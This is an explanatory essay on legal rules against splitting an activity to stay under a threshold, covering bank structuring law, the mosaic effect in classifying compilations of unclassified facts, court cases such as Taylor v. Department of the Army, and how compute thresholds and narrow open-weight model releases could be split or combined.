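# Rules against splitting an activity to stay under a limit: the mosaic effect, the law against structuring, and AI releases

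## What is a rule against splitting, and why do limits need one?

Many laws apply only above a certain amount. A US bank must report a cash deposit of $10,001 but not one of $9,000. A company that trains a very large AI model in the European Union has duties that the maker of a small one does not. A threshold is the amount or level at which a legal duty or ban begins. People can often stay under a threshold without doing any less, by dividing one activity into parts that each fall below it. Splitting means any such division, whatever the reason for it. A rule against splitting either counts the parts together or forbids dividing an activity to stay under the threshold.

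Take a woman with $27,000 in cash who pays it into her bank as three deposits of $9,000. US banks must file a currency transaction report, a form that goes to the government, on cash transactions of more than $10,000. None of her deposits is that large, though the whole is nearly three times the limit. (The limit itself may move. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) has Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the department may raise it.)

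*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on how US agencies decide what to keep secret, recounts a hypothetical in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the full list of 500 locations is classified. The chapter leaves unanswered whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 locations would be classified.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because it would make splitting only a little harder and would affect many more people who aren't trying to avoid the limit. If banks had to report everything over $5,000, the woman would make six deposits of $4,500, and the banks would have to file forms on a great many customers who had never thought about the limit.

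### Adding and combining

In both the deposit and silo cases, the parts are harmless alone but matter together. The parts combine in different ways in the two cases.

A clerk who knows nothing about a customer can still add up three cash deposits of $9,000 and get $27,000. Someone who splits a sum A to keep each deposit at or under a threshold T needs at least A/T deposits, rounded up. With a threshold of $10,000, $27,000 takes at least three deposits and $1 million takes at least a hundred. Larger sums therefore require more trips to the bank and leave more records.

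Pieces of information that are each harmless alone can reveal something sensitive together, which is usually called the mosaic effect. An enemy who learns the location of one missile silo knows where one missile is. An enemy who has the full list of silos, and knows it is full, also knows how many missiles there are and what an attack would have to hit to destroy them all. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes the legal scholar David Pozen, who says such pieces "can take on added significance" when combined. In a recent example, the CIA reportedly sent the White House an unclassified email in February 2025 listing everyone it had hired in the previous two years. Fredman (2025), in *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries*, related the episode to a principle that CIA officers learn on their first day, that separate pieces of information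 can together reveal sensitive intelligence.

Mosaic theory is the legal argument, based on the mosaic effect, that the government may withhold information that is harmless on its own because of what it could reveal when combined with other information. Investment analysts use the same term for forming a view of a company from many small facts, none of which would move the share price alone.

Pieces of information can add up, as bank deposits do, as well as combine. The US Atomic Energy Commission described both in a 1959 bulletin, which *Classification of Compilations of Information* reprints. Some technical data combine, in that they are harmless until a reader can connect them with a particular programme. Production and shipping records can add up. Each may cover only a minor quantity or a short period, but together they can give away a secret because someone who gathers enough of them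 can work out a total.

Adding is much easier for a lawmaker to deal with than combining, because the lawmaker can set a total. No formula can show that a combination is harmless because its parts are. Two pieces might be enough to reveal a secret, while 499 might not. Privacy law has the same problem with phone and location records. Just Security reports that the law professor Orin Kerr has questioned how a court could tell when a mosaic exists.

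### Counting the parts, or asking about the purpose

Laws deal with splitting in two main ways. An aggregate test applies the threshold to all the parts combined, regardless of intent. An intent test forbids splitting an activity in order to avoid the threshold.

US banking law uses both. *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), explains that banks must add up the cash transactions one person makes in a single day and report them if they total more than $10,000, which is an aggregate test. The leaflet also warns customers about structuring, the crime of arranging cash transactions so that a required report is not made. Whether someone is guilty of structuring depends on their intent.

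Two of the leaflet's examples show how the tests differ. John sells his truck for $15,000 in cash. Hoping to avoid a report, he deposits $7,500 in the morning and the remaining $7,500 with another employee later that day. His deposits meet both tests, because the day's total is over the limit and he split the money to hide it. Jane needs $18,000 for her wood-carving business and, also hoping to avoid a report, cashes a $9,000 cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday. Neither day's total is over $10,000, so her transactions do not meet the aggregate test, but she has still committed the crime. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a letter to a financial institution, confirms that deposits on different business days do not have to be added together but are still structuring if the customer meant to avoid the report.

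To apply an aggregate test, an official needs a rule about which parts belong together (here, same person and same day) and then adds them up. The official doesn't have to establish intent. The drawback is that the test also catches people who had no thought of evasion, such as a shopkeeper who banks $7,500 at noon and another $7,500 at closing time because business was good. This hardly matters in banking, since the consequence is a form and, as the leaflet explains, handling large amounts of cash is not generally forbidden. It would matter much more if the consequence were a ban.

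The test also misses anyone who learns when the counting period ends. Bob, another character in the leaflet, has $24,000 from illegal activities and wires it in amounts of $6,000, sometimes skipping a day. A longer counting period would catch Bob only until he learned to wait longer, and it would also catch more shopkeepers.

An intent test has no such edge for Bob to find, but it requires proof of purpose, which is hard to observe. Suppose a shopkeeper takes $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday and banks each day's takings. On paper, these deposits look much like Jane's. A prosecutor who relies on the pattern may convict the shopkeeper, while one who insists on something like a confession will fail to convict Jane or anyone else who varies the amounts and keeps quiet. FinCEN describes a real case in which the owner of a limousine service deposited about $140,000 in roughly 15 visits over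 five months of 2007. All but two of the deposits were between $9,000 and $9,900, and none reached $10,000. The court convicted him of structuring but acquitted him on a further structuring charge, so even a pattern this suspicious did not settle every count.

The intent test also misses harm that comes from the whole, which occurs whether or not anyone meant to split anything. This matters more for secrets than for cash. If an agency innocently publishes 500 silo locations one at a time, the enemy still gets the full list, whereas a shopkeeper who innocently stays under $10,000 only deprives the government of a report it probably had little use for.

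### Models, weights and training compute

AI raises the same problem in both its forms, adding and combining. A few terms come first.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer adjusts during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send in requests. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run, change or combine them. Open source is a stronger form of openness. In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, a researcher named Landay says that open weights are about "Can I run this?", while open source is about whether a person can trust the model, improve it and build on it.

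Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is ten million billion billion, and 10^26 is ten times that. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed.

The article gives several reasons why lawmakers like compute as a trigger. More compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more harm. Developers can estimate the figure before they start training, and outsiders can check it afterwards because cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hours. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, which could not afford to cross it. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But compute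 is only an indirect measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that regulators should use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not decide from compute alone what safeguards a model needs.

Computing operations add up just as dollars do, so people can evade a compute threshold the same way they evade a cash threshold, by splitting the total into smaller amounts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explicitly compares this to structuring, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run among several cloud providers to avoid oversight.

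Some dangerous models would fall under a compute threshold without being split. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 large language model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that when researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

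### Narrow models open, general models closed

A limit on releases could instead depend on a model's breadth. A narrow model does one kind of task, such as playing Go or predicting protein shapes, while a general model can be used for almost anything. A rule could let developers publish the weights of narrow models but require them to keep general models closed. People would keep much of what they value in open weights, including private use on their own machines and research that others can repeat. Developers could still monitor the systems with the widest range of possible misuse and cut off abusers.

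The nearest detailed proposal is *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which sorts AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning are deliberately limited, and their weights can be open. Systems for research and development may be open or restricted, depending on how capable they are. Only vetted organisations would have access to frontier systems, the most capable ones, and the public could not download their weights. The tiers depend more on capability than on breadth, and Toh and Jain would put a system specialised for biological design in a higher tier than an equally capable general-purpose system. After MegaSyn that seems right, and any rule that opened narrow models would need a similar exception.

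Other works approach the idea differently. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for "selective openness". Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay against building AI that replaces people, calls on developers to concentrate on controllable tools, many of them narrow. It also calls for strong restrictions on the public release of powerful systems, arguing that users can generally strip the safeguards from an open model. It does not go as far as calling for the release of narrow models.

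Suppose a government adopted the rule. A developer could then publish a model that writes code, another that reads the chemistry literature, another that makes plans, and a small program that passes work between them. Each of these is a component, a separately released model or part of a model that can be joined to others. Each is narrow, but a user who joins them may get a system that isn't. Keep The Future Human recommends building systems this way, from parts that are each far from general, with only the combined system being both general and highly capable. Its reason is that people can follow what passes between the parts. After an open release, though, whoever assembles the parts decides whether anyone monitors what passes between them.

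The same thing can happen with autonomy. Toh and Jain grade systems from those that only respond to prompts up to those that can acquire resources or start further agents, and push the more autonomous grades towards the closed tier. But a developer could publish a model that only answers prompts and, a month later, publish software that lets it act for days at a time. Toh and Jain know that users modify open models and wrap them in agents. They accept this for weak systems because the worst that a modified version can do is limited, which is plausible for one weak model but less clear for six that fit together.

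Breadth has no unit of measurement. An official can add up the compute behind five models and compare the total with 10^25, but the total may not show whether the models work together as a general system. Five unrelated models could exceed the limit and be no more useful together than apart, while a well-matched set could work as a general system far below it. The result depends on how the models fit together, so the case is more like the silos than the deposits. Purpose is also hard to establish, because developers have an ordinary commercial reason to make small, specialised models, which are cheaper to run.

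Timing makes the problem worse for AI releases. A bank can file its report after the last deposit of the day and lose nothing by waiting. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall those copies, so a regulator who adds up the components after the last one is released learns of the problem too late to prevent it.

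## When can a collection of unclassified facts be a secret?

US agencies may classify a collection of individually unclassified facts, which secrecy law calls a compilation, only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" between them. This rule is in section 1.7(e) of Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out how the government classifies national security information. The association must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual facts must not already reveal it.

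The written standards are fairly strict. An official with the power to classify must reasonably expect that disclosure could damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must belong to the government, come from it or be under its control, and it must concern one of eight subjects, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources. It is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, so a vague feeling that some facts are more harmful together does not justify classifying them.

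Officials still cite the order as in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) is the part of the National Archives that supervises classification. In August 2026 its director wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that the order defines the rules. ISOO (2026) also treated the order and its implementing directive as binding in a March notice to agencies.

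That directive, ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), sets out who decides whether a combination of facts is classified. Agencies keep classification guides that list what is classified and at what level. If a guide already covers a combination, an employee who writes a document containing it applies the guide. If the combination reveals something new, the employee must refer it to an original classification authority, meaning the president, the vice president, an agency head or an official who holds the power by written delegation.

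When unclassified paragraphs are classified only in combination, each keeps its own (U), for unclassified, while the document as a whole carries the higher marking. A document can therefore be Secret without containing a Secret paragraph. The writer must add instructions on when the paragraphs are classified together and when they are not. ISOO's booklet *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010, revised 2018) includes an example in which four paragraphs give the weight, height, length and cost of an imaginary widget. The weight and height together are Secret, and every other combination is unclassified.

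Another example in the booklet comes from an imaginary guide to reports on military outages and failures. One report is unclassified, but two or more "within the same document" are Secret. The booklet doesn't explain why the second report makes the difference, and the rule is easy to get around. If an employee puts two reports in separate documents, both documents are unclassified, yet an enemy who obtains both learns exactly what the Secret document would have revealed. The employee could split the reports this way without any bad intention.

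### The keystone rule

Arvin Quist thought that agencies should not classify compilations like these at all. He wrote *Classification of Compilations of Information* in 1991, under an earlier executive order, when he was the classification officer at the Department of Energy's K-25 Site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He argued that if an enemy can collect the items too, classifying the collection protects nothing. It still costs money and makes people take other classification markings less seriously.

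Quist's argument rests on what classifiers sometimes call the keystone principle. This rule, which the Department of Energy applies to nuclear secrets, forbids officials to divide classified information so that all its parts are unclassified. Quist compares dividing the information to cutting up a secret photograph like a jigsaw puzzle. Officials can release many of the pieces, but they must hold back at least one key piece so that nobody can assemble the whole picture. He could not cite a source for the rule because the guides that contained it were classified or restricted. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission had already told its classifiers that a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified, and that if a whole area is classified, some of the data in it must be too.

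Quist reasons that if every secret has at least one secret part, a collection with no secret parts contains no secret. He therefore proposes that officials never classify a compilation whose items are all unclassified, unless the compiler has added substantive information.

Quist's rule has an exception for collections that involve expertise. The rule covers a clerk's table of the road distances between a state's cities, compiled from public maps, because the table is useful but adds no new knowledge. The *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics* falls under the exception because experts chose which measurements to trust. Officials could classify what an expert adds, or the link between the addition and the older material, in the ordinary way.

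The logic is sound, but it assumes that officials have followed the keystone rule, which instructs them to keep back a piece of every puzzle, and they may not have. Quist acknowledges that his conclusion holds only if nobody has made an error in classifying the pieces.

Quist also makes a weaker argument. The executive order in force when he wrote, like Obama's, let agencies classify only information that the government owned, produced or controlled. Quist reasons that the government doesn't control unclassified papers in the required sense, because they are kept in unlocked offices, and so it can't classify a collection of them. But the order required only one of the three conditions, and a list typed up by an Army office is produced by the government, wherever the office keeps it.

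### Associations and totals

Quist's position is less extreme than it sounds, because he excludes cases where one fact changes the meaning of another. He calls these associations and doesn't object to classifying them. Suppose a factory's order for an alloy and the existence of a warhead are both unclassified. The fact that the alloy is for the warhead might still be secret. Anyone who writes a document connecting the two discloses this third fact, which officials can classify without a special theory about compilations.

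Totals are different again. When a year of shipping records gives away a plant's output, no one record is the key piece.

The Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 bulletin also gave instructions for both problems. When facts reveal a secret in combination, officials should classify whatever indicates the connection between them. When records reveal a secret by accumulating, officials should classify enough of them that nobody can assemble a revealing number from the rest. The bulletin did not consider this overclassification, because classifiers should judge a record by what it reveals alongside other information, and not by its content alone. Both instructions follow the keystone rule because they protect the whole by withholding some of its parts.

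### Is every secret compilation a mistake?

Quist therefore concludes that when a compilation reveals a secret, one of its items probably should have been classified from the start, and the remedy is to correct the classification guide. His example is a set of Defense Department bulletins that listed the unclassified titles of research projects. The department began classifying the bulletins because the titles, read together, showed the direction of its research. Quist argues that if the direction was secret and the titles revealed it, the titles should have been classified, because otherwise an enemy could gather them and see the same trend.

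To avoid such mistakes, an official has to consider what a reader could infer by combining a document with related information that has already been released, as well as whether the document is harmless by itself. Quist says a classifier must assume that anyone who receives the document is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all of that information.

The Defense Department disagreed. Under its 1982 regulation, as Quist quotes it, a compilation of unclassified items should normally be unclassified, but it could be classified in unusual cases where the combination "provides an added factor that warrants classification". An appeals court relied on an added factor that same year, in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*. Quist replies that the department's added factors were really associations.

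Quist also has a theory about why the department favored classifying compilations. Its staff had to classify documents paragraph by paragraph. Someone who judges each paragraph separately can easily miss what the paragraphs reveal together, and then needs a doctrine of compilations to correct the mistake. This was part of the reason the Department of Energy did not mark nuclear documents this way. Quist admits that he is oversimplifying, but the widget example fits his theory well, because the document is Secret even though every paragraph is marked (U).

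In 1956 a committee set up by the defense secretary and led by a former assistant secretary named Coolidge also questioned the Defense Department's practice. It listed the classifying of such compilations as an example of the department's "attempt to do the impossible".

Obama's order falls between the two positions. Like the Defense Department's position, it allows officials to classify a collection whose items are all unclassified, but only if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship. That is close to the one case Quist would have allowed. The order is less clear about totals. Perhaps a year's output counts as a "relationship" between shipping records, though that would be a loose use of the word.

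The claim that there must have been a mistake is convincing when one agency holds all the pieces and can decide about them in advance, as the Atomic Energy Commission often could, but much less convincing when the pieces come from different places. If one agency publishes the widget's weight, and a hobbyist later measures its height from a photograph, the agency may have made no error that anyone could have seen at the time.

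An agency may be unable to correct even a real mistake. Under Obama's order, it can reclassify information it has declassified and released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Under ISOO's directive, agencies are to consider how often people have viewed material on the internet and whether anyone has copied it. The titles may already be in many libraries by the time somebody notices what they reveal together.

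### Making the enemy do the work

An agency in that position might still prefer not to hand over the finished collection, because the enemy would need time to find the public items and put them together.

Quist considers an exception under which officials could classify a compilation if making it took substantial effort and an enemy would need about the same effort to reproduce it. The analogy is to scientific data that a rival could produce by well-known methods, which agencies sometimes classify only to make the rival spend its own resources producing it. A guideline from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, defined substantial effort as 15 person-years.

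Quist rejects the exception. He argues that producing scientific data takes expertise even when the methods are routine, while these compilations take only labour. This doesn't seem like a very good reason. If the purpose is to make an enemy do 15 person-years of work, it hardly matters whether physicists or clerks do it. A better objection is that clerical work has become much faster. A search that would have kept a roomful of clerks busy in 1991 may now take a computer an afternoon, so the exception would protect little of what Quist had in mind.

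Quist finds further support in trade secret law, which lets a business stop others from misusing information that is valuable and not generally known. A manufacturer cannot claim a trade secret in a string of common workshop practices merely because it uses them together. It can claim one if the combination is unique and gives it a competitive advantage, even when every component is publicly known. The effort of compiling public information doesn't count. Quist sees this as matching his own rule, because the law protects the insight someone added and not the collecting. He argues that copyright law is similar because it protects an original selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves.

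However, trade secret law does protect some combinations whose parts are all public, which is roughly what the Defense Department wanted for compilations. A combination can be worth hiding even after its parts are public, because a rival may not know which parts to combine. For example, 1,000 public facts form 499,500 possible pairs, so if only one pair matters, knowing which one is valuable.

Quist's imaginary reader, who knows and understands everything public, would notice the pair of facts without help. Real readers might not, but ISOO's widget document makes the pair easy to spot, because its note explaining that weight and height are Secret together is itself marked unclassified (U).

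### Does the damage add up?

Quist uses arithmetic to argue that officials should not classify a compilation of unclassified items. Officials classify information when its release would damage national security, so by definition, releasing an unclassified item does zero damage. Any number of zeros adds up to zero, so releasing the compilation does no damage either.

The trouble is that this assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. People who believe in the mosaic effect don't think that a lot of zeros add up to something. They deny that damage adds in this way at all. Write D(A) for the damage from releasing A alone, and D(A, B) for the damage from releasing both A and B. Quist needs

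D(A, B) = D(A) + D(B).

In the widget example, the weight and the height each score 0 alone but are Secret together, which contradicts the equation.

There is a version of the argument that works. Instead of scoring each item alone, score it by the extra damage it does once the earlier items are out:

D(A, B) = D(A) + [D(A, B) − D(A)].

This is true however the items interact and however many there are. If each new item does zero extra damage, the whole collection does zero damage. If the height is already public, releasing the weight does all the damage of a Secret disclosure, so an official who scores each item by the extra damage it does will withhold the weight. Quist's demanding reader serves this purpose. But in this form the arithmetic gives no new support to the keystone rule, because the zeros are correct only if officials have already withheld the item that completes the picture.

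Even an official who knows everything that is public can miss the combined damage from many small disclosures. "Unclassified" means that nobody could identify enough damage to justify classifying an item, and Obama's order tells officials to resolve significant doubts in favour of openness, so an unclassified item may still do some damage. Suppose that each of a hundred items does damage of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is just enough to make information Confidential. Each item will pass, but together they reach 1. Scoring them all as zero is like treating a $9,000 deposit as no money because it doesn't require a report. Looking at the extra damage from each item won't help either, because it is always only 0.01, so somebody has to keep a running total.

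Quist notes an exception in a footnote for cases where officials have to weigh risks against benefits. The risks of several items may be separate while their benefits overlap. Suppose that releasing each of ten documents would do 1 unit of harm, and that any one of them would give the public the same useful lesson, worth 5 units. Releasing any one of them is worthwhile, but releasing all ten does 10 units of harm for the same 5 units of benefit.

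### A hundred Confidential items

If damage adds up across unclassified items, it should also add up across items that are already classified. Quist supposes that a Confidential item does damage of 1, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. Then 100 Confidential items do as much damage as one Secret item, so a document that contains all of them should be Secret. In the same way, 100 Secret items would make a document Top Secret.

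Quist requires the items to be different, meaning that they must not reveal essentially the same thing. For example, a list of 100 Confidential codes that all open the same computer system should stay Confidential, because an enemy needs only one code to get in and the other 99 add very little. This is sensible, but it implies that the harm from a collection isn't simply the sum of the harm from each item. If overlap between the items can make a collection less harmful than that sum, a good fit between them could presumably make it more harmful.

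Quist thinks the rule is sound in theory. The difficulty of scoring damage doesn't trouble him much, since classifiers have to make such judgments anyway. Nor does the choice of 100 as the ratio between levels, which he regards as a matter of policy. But he advises against the rule because of what would happen if an office used it.

At the Department of Energy, an employee with an L clearance could see Confidential nuclear information but not Secret nuclear information, which required a Q clearance. An L-cleared employee could read a Confidential report with 60 items, or another with 50 different items. But an employee who read both would have 110 items and so, under the rule, would possess Secret information without the required clearance. Quist asks what the security department should do then. It could request a higher clearance for the employee or punish whoever supplied the second report.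 The problem would keep happening, because anyone who stays in a job long enough will read more than 100 Confidential items.

The rule is based on the number of items in a single document, but a person can learn facts from many documents. To apply it properly, the department would need a record of everything each employee had ever read.

US policy has nevertheless moved some way towards the rule. According to ISOO's marking booklet, a 2017 notice extended classification by compilation to items that are already classified at a lower level. ISOO still listed that notice in late 2026 and did not include it among those it had cancelled. In the booklet's example, the details of a mission are Confidential and so is its location, but a document containing both is Secret. A guide names the two facts that must not appear together, which is much easier to follow than counting points up to 100. Quist's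 difficulty remains, however, because an employee with access to Confidential papers can read about the mission in one document and the location in another.

### Twenty-three missile silos

The missile silo puzzle is a simple example of this problem, since the location of one silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 together are classified. Quist takes the puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith, who asked whether 23, 498 or 499 locations would be classified.

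Under the keystone rule, the puzzle's premise that each silo's location is unclassified on its own is mistaken. If it were true, someone could request the locations one at a time and eventually have all 500 without ever receiving a classified answer. The government therefore has to keep some locations secret, even though nothing distinguishes them from the ones it releases.

How many silo locations the government must keep secret depends on how many would do harm if released together. Suppose there are N silos and any k locations together reveal too much. The government can then release at most k − 1 of them, so it must classify at least N − k + 1. If only the complete list of 500 does harm, one secret location is enough. If 499 locations are too many, it needs two, and if 23 are too many, it needs 478. The Atomic Energy Commission's instruction about shipping records follows the same rule,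 without the numbers. The formula doesn't supply k, which is what Smith was asking about, and there may be no natural threshold, since the 23rd location is probably about as harmful as the 22nd. The government also has to keep track of which locations it has released, and the secrecy fails if someone finds the others by satellite.

If the secret is the number of missiles, the sensitive fact is that the list is complete. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Quist quotes, allows officials to classify the completeness of a compilation as a fact in its own right. If the secret is where an enemy would have to aim, each location reveals one target and the harm grows with each silo, so it is hard to see why the first location was unclassified.

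## Have courts tested the claim that harmless pieces combine?

Courts have seldom tested this claim. Since 1972, US judges have repeatedly accepted that harmless pieces of information can combine into something harmful, but they have usually asked only whether an official's account of the danger was plausible, not whether the pieces in question would combine that way.

Most of the cases arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can refuse only under one of nine exemptions, and if the requester sues, the agency must justify its refusal to a judge who considers the matter afresh. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute, and Exemption 7(A) covers law enforcement records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings.

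### From a spy's book to a lawyer's bill

Later courts took their preferred wording for this claim from the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Marchetti had worked at the CIA for almost 14 years and had promised in writing not to disclose its secrets. After resigning, he published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency and planned a nonfiction book about the CIA. The appeals court upheld an order that he show the CIA his writing before publication, but only so that it could remove classified information. Judges could then review whether a passage was classified and whether it was already public, but not whether it should have been classified, partly because a fact that seems trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who knows the context.

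The Fourth Circuit used the mosaic effect as a reason for judges not to review classification decisions. It did not let the CIA suppress unclassified facts, because it thought the First Amendment forbade that. Judge Craven agreed with the result but objected to ruling out review entirely. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and let the challenger try to prove otherwise.

Later events give Craven some support. The government first demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti's later book, *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, but reduced the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the book. The government may have had other reasons for giving way, but it is hard to believe that all 339 passages were essential pieces of a larger picture.

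The word "mosaic" comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The same court decided most of the cases that follow. Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War sued, alleging that the National Security Agency (NSA), which had put about 1,200 Americans on its watchlists, had intercepted their international messages. They wanted the NSA to say whether it had done so, and argued that a yes or no would reveal nothing about its methods.

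The court called this argument naive. Suppose a foreign organisation had cabled one plaintiff and telephoned another. If the NSA admitted intercepting the cable and denied intercepting the call, the organisation would have a good clue that the agency was watching the cables and not the telephone line. With 27 answers, it could learn much more. The court wrote that intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

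That inference is easy to follow and seems right. Accepting it also meant that the plaintiffs could not pursue their claims about the interceptions, because they needed the fact that the NSA refused to confirm. The trial judge had at least read secret affidavits and questioned an NSA official in private. The appeals court required only a reasonable danger that an answer would expose secrets, and gave the government's view of that danger the "utmost deference".

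The argument was much weaker in the D.C. Circuit's *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980). Morton Halperin had asked for the bills of private lawyers who worked for the CIA. The agency replied that a trained analyst could infer the size and nature of a covert operation from the size of a bill. The court admitted this was less convincing than the agency's case for hiding the lawyers' names. It upheld the secrecy anyway, reasoning that a piece of intelligence information, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, may help someone place other pieces "even when the individual piece is not of obvious importance in itself".

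Halperin objected that the predicted harm was speculative. The court answered that any prediction of harm is speculative to some extent, and noted a CIA official's point that a competent enemy leaves no sign of what it has learned. Both points are fair, but together they mean that an absence of known harm never counts against the agency. The court would accept an agency's statement if it was reasonably detailed and plausible, unless there was contrary evidence or evidence of bad faith, which someone who has not seen the documents will rarely have.

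Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour in which some researchers gave people LSD and other dangerous drugs without telling them. A lawyer and a doctor asked who had done the research. The CIA named the 59 institutions that agreed to be named, but withheld the names of 21 others and all 185 private researchers. The justices allowed this because a statute protected the researchers as intelligence sources, and a knowledgeable observer who learned an institution's name might deduce who had worked there.

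This is a modest use of mosaic theory, since the secret is definite and the institution offers an obvious way to identify the person. But the justices quoted the general passages about trivial facts and jigsaw pieces, and held that the CIA's director, who knows "the whole picture", deserves great deference. The D.C. Circuit (2003) later relied on those passages in a case with hundreds of pieces and a far less definite secret.

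### A reporter and 168 units

The D.C. Circuit's *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) is the case that bears most directly on splitting. In July 1980 Jack Taylor, a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman*, requested the readiness ratings of 168 battalions and separate commands, which made up all the Army's major combat units. Each had four ratings, for personnel, training, equipment on hand and equipment condition, so he was requesting 672 numbers.

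An Army regulation stated that the four ratings of a single unit were unclassified. The Army's lawyers argued that the sentence referred only to the raw data behind the ratings, but neither court accepted this. The Army also argued that the ratings were secret as a compilation, and it could show how they combined. General Moore, one of its witnesses, explained that a unit's overall rating was typically the same as the worst of its four ratings. Anyone with the overall ratings of a division's units could then use a formula in the Army's regulations to work out the state of the division. With the ratings of all 168 units, an enemy could do this for the entire Army.

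Another general, Richardson, gave an example. The Soviet Union presumably knew how many weapons an air defence section was supposed to have. It would learn from the ratings which battalions were short of weapons or had broken ones, and since it also knew where each battalion was, it could work out where the defences were weak.

The trial judge was not persuaded and ordered the Army to release the ratings within ten days. Among other things, he doubted that the ratings revealed much, since at least 25 factors went into each one. He also questioned protecting the compilation, because 168 people could each ask about one unit, receive an unclassified answer, and then combine their answers.

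The D.C. Circuit reversed. It accepted that the full set revealed something extra, and deferred to the Army on whether that justified classification under the compilation rule. It gave two answers to the judge's point about separate requests.

One reason was that an earlier court had rejected a similar argument. In that case Halperin had asked the National Security Council for lists of document titles. The council conceded that releasing a few titles would be harmless, but the judge saw no reasonable way "to slice the list thin enough" to remove the danger and still have a list. This does not really answer the objection. It may be hard for an agency to decide which part to give one requester, but the trial judge in Taylor's case was worried about 168 requesters who had each already chosen a part.

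General Richardson gave the other answer. He was confident that the Army would have noticed "at a very early stage" if anyone had been collecting the ratings one by one. He said whoever received a request would have called headquarters, which would have replied that the information could not be released.

But if headquarters would have refused even the first request, the Army was treating each unit's ratings as secret, whatever its regulation said, and did not need a theory about compilations. If headquarters would have released a few units' ratings and then stopped, it needed a running count of what it had released to all requesters, and Richardson described no such count. The Army filed his statement only after the trial judge had ruled, when it asked for reconsideration.

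The Army began changing the regulation within a week of headquarters learning of Taylor's request, and by late September all four ratings were at least Confidential. This is close to Quist's remedy of classifying the pieces. The old regulation had been faulty even for one unit, because it made the unit's overall rating at least Confidential but left unclassified the four ratings from which anyone could usually work it out.

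*Taylor* is therefore good evidence for the mosaic effect, because a reader can check the steps. It does little to show that an agency can stop people from splitting a request while still releasing the pieces. Counting requests by requester, as banks count transactions by customer, would not help, since people can share what they receive.

### The names of the detainees

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government detained more than 700 people and refused to name most of them. The Center for National Security Studies and other groups asked for the names under FOIA. In August 2002 a trial judge ordered the government to release the names, but not the dates and places of arrest, and let detainees opt out.

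The government had argued that terrorists could use the whole list to reconstruct the investigation. The trial judge held that mosaic theory applied only to Exemption 1, which covers classified information. The government was relying mainly on Exemption 7(A), which required it to justify withholding each name separately.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed in June 2003, holding that a complete list would show terrorists where the investigation was concentrated and which of their members the government had missed. The second inference depends on the list being complete. If a cell has ten members and four are on a complete list, the other six can be fairly sure that they are still free to act. They could infer very little from a partial list with the same four names. The majority stressed that the groups had asked for every name, not "bits and pieces".

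The reasoning is sensible if the detainees included terrorists. The trial judge had found no evidence of this in the government's statements, and thought terrorist groups probably already knew which of their members were in custody. If most of the detainees were innocent, the list would mainly have shown where investigators had looked and found nothing. That might still help a terrorist, but it would also help citizens check whether the government was detaining the wrong people. The majority did not resolve this, because it thought judges were badly placed to second-guess officials on national security.

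The vote was 2 to 1. Judge Tatel, dissenting, thought the public's interest in how the government treated the detainees clearly outweighed the detainees' privacy, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003), which was one of the plaintiffs. The Nation, a magazine that had also sued, noted in *Anonymous Detentions Ruled Legal* that the Justice Department's inspector general had found "significant problems" with the detentions earlier that month. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2004 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'*, 2004).

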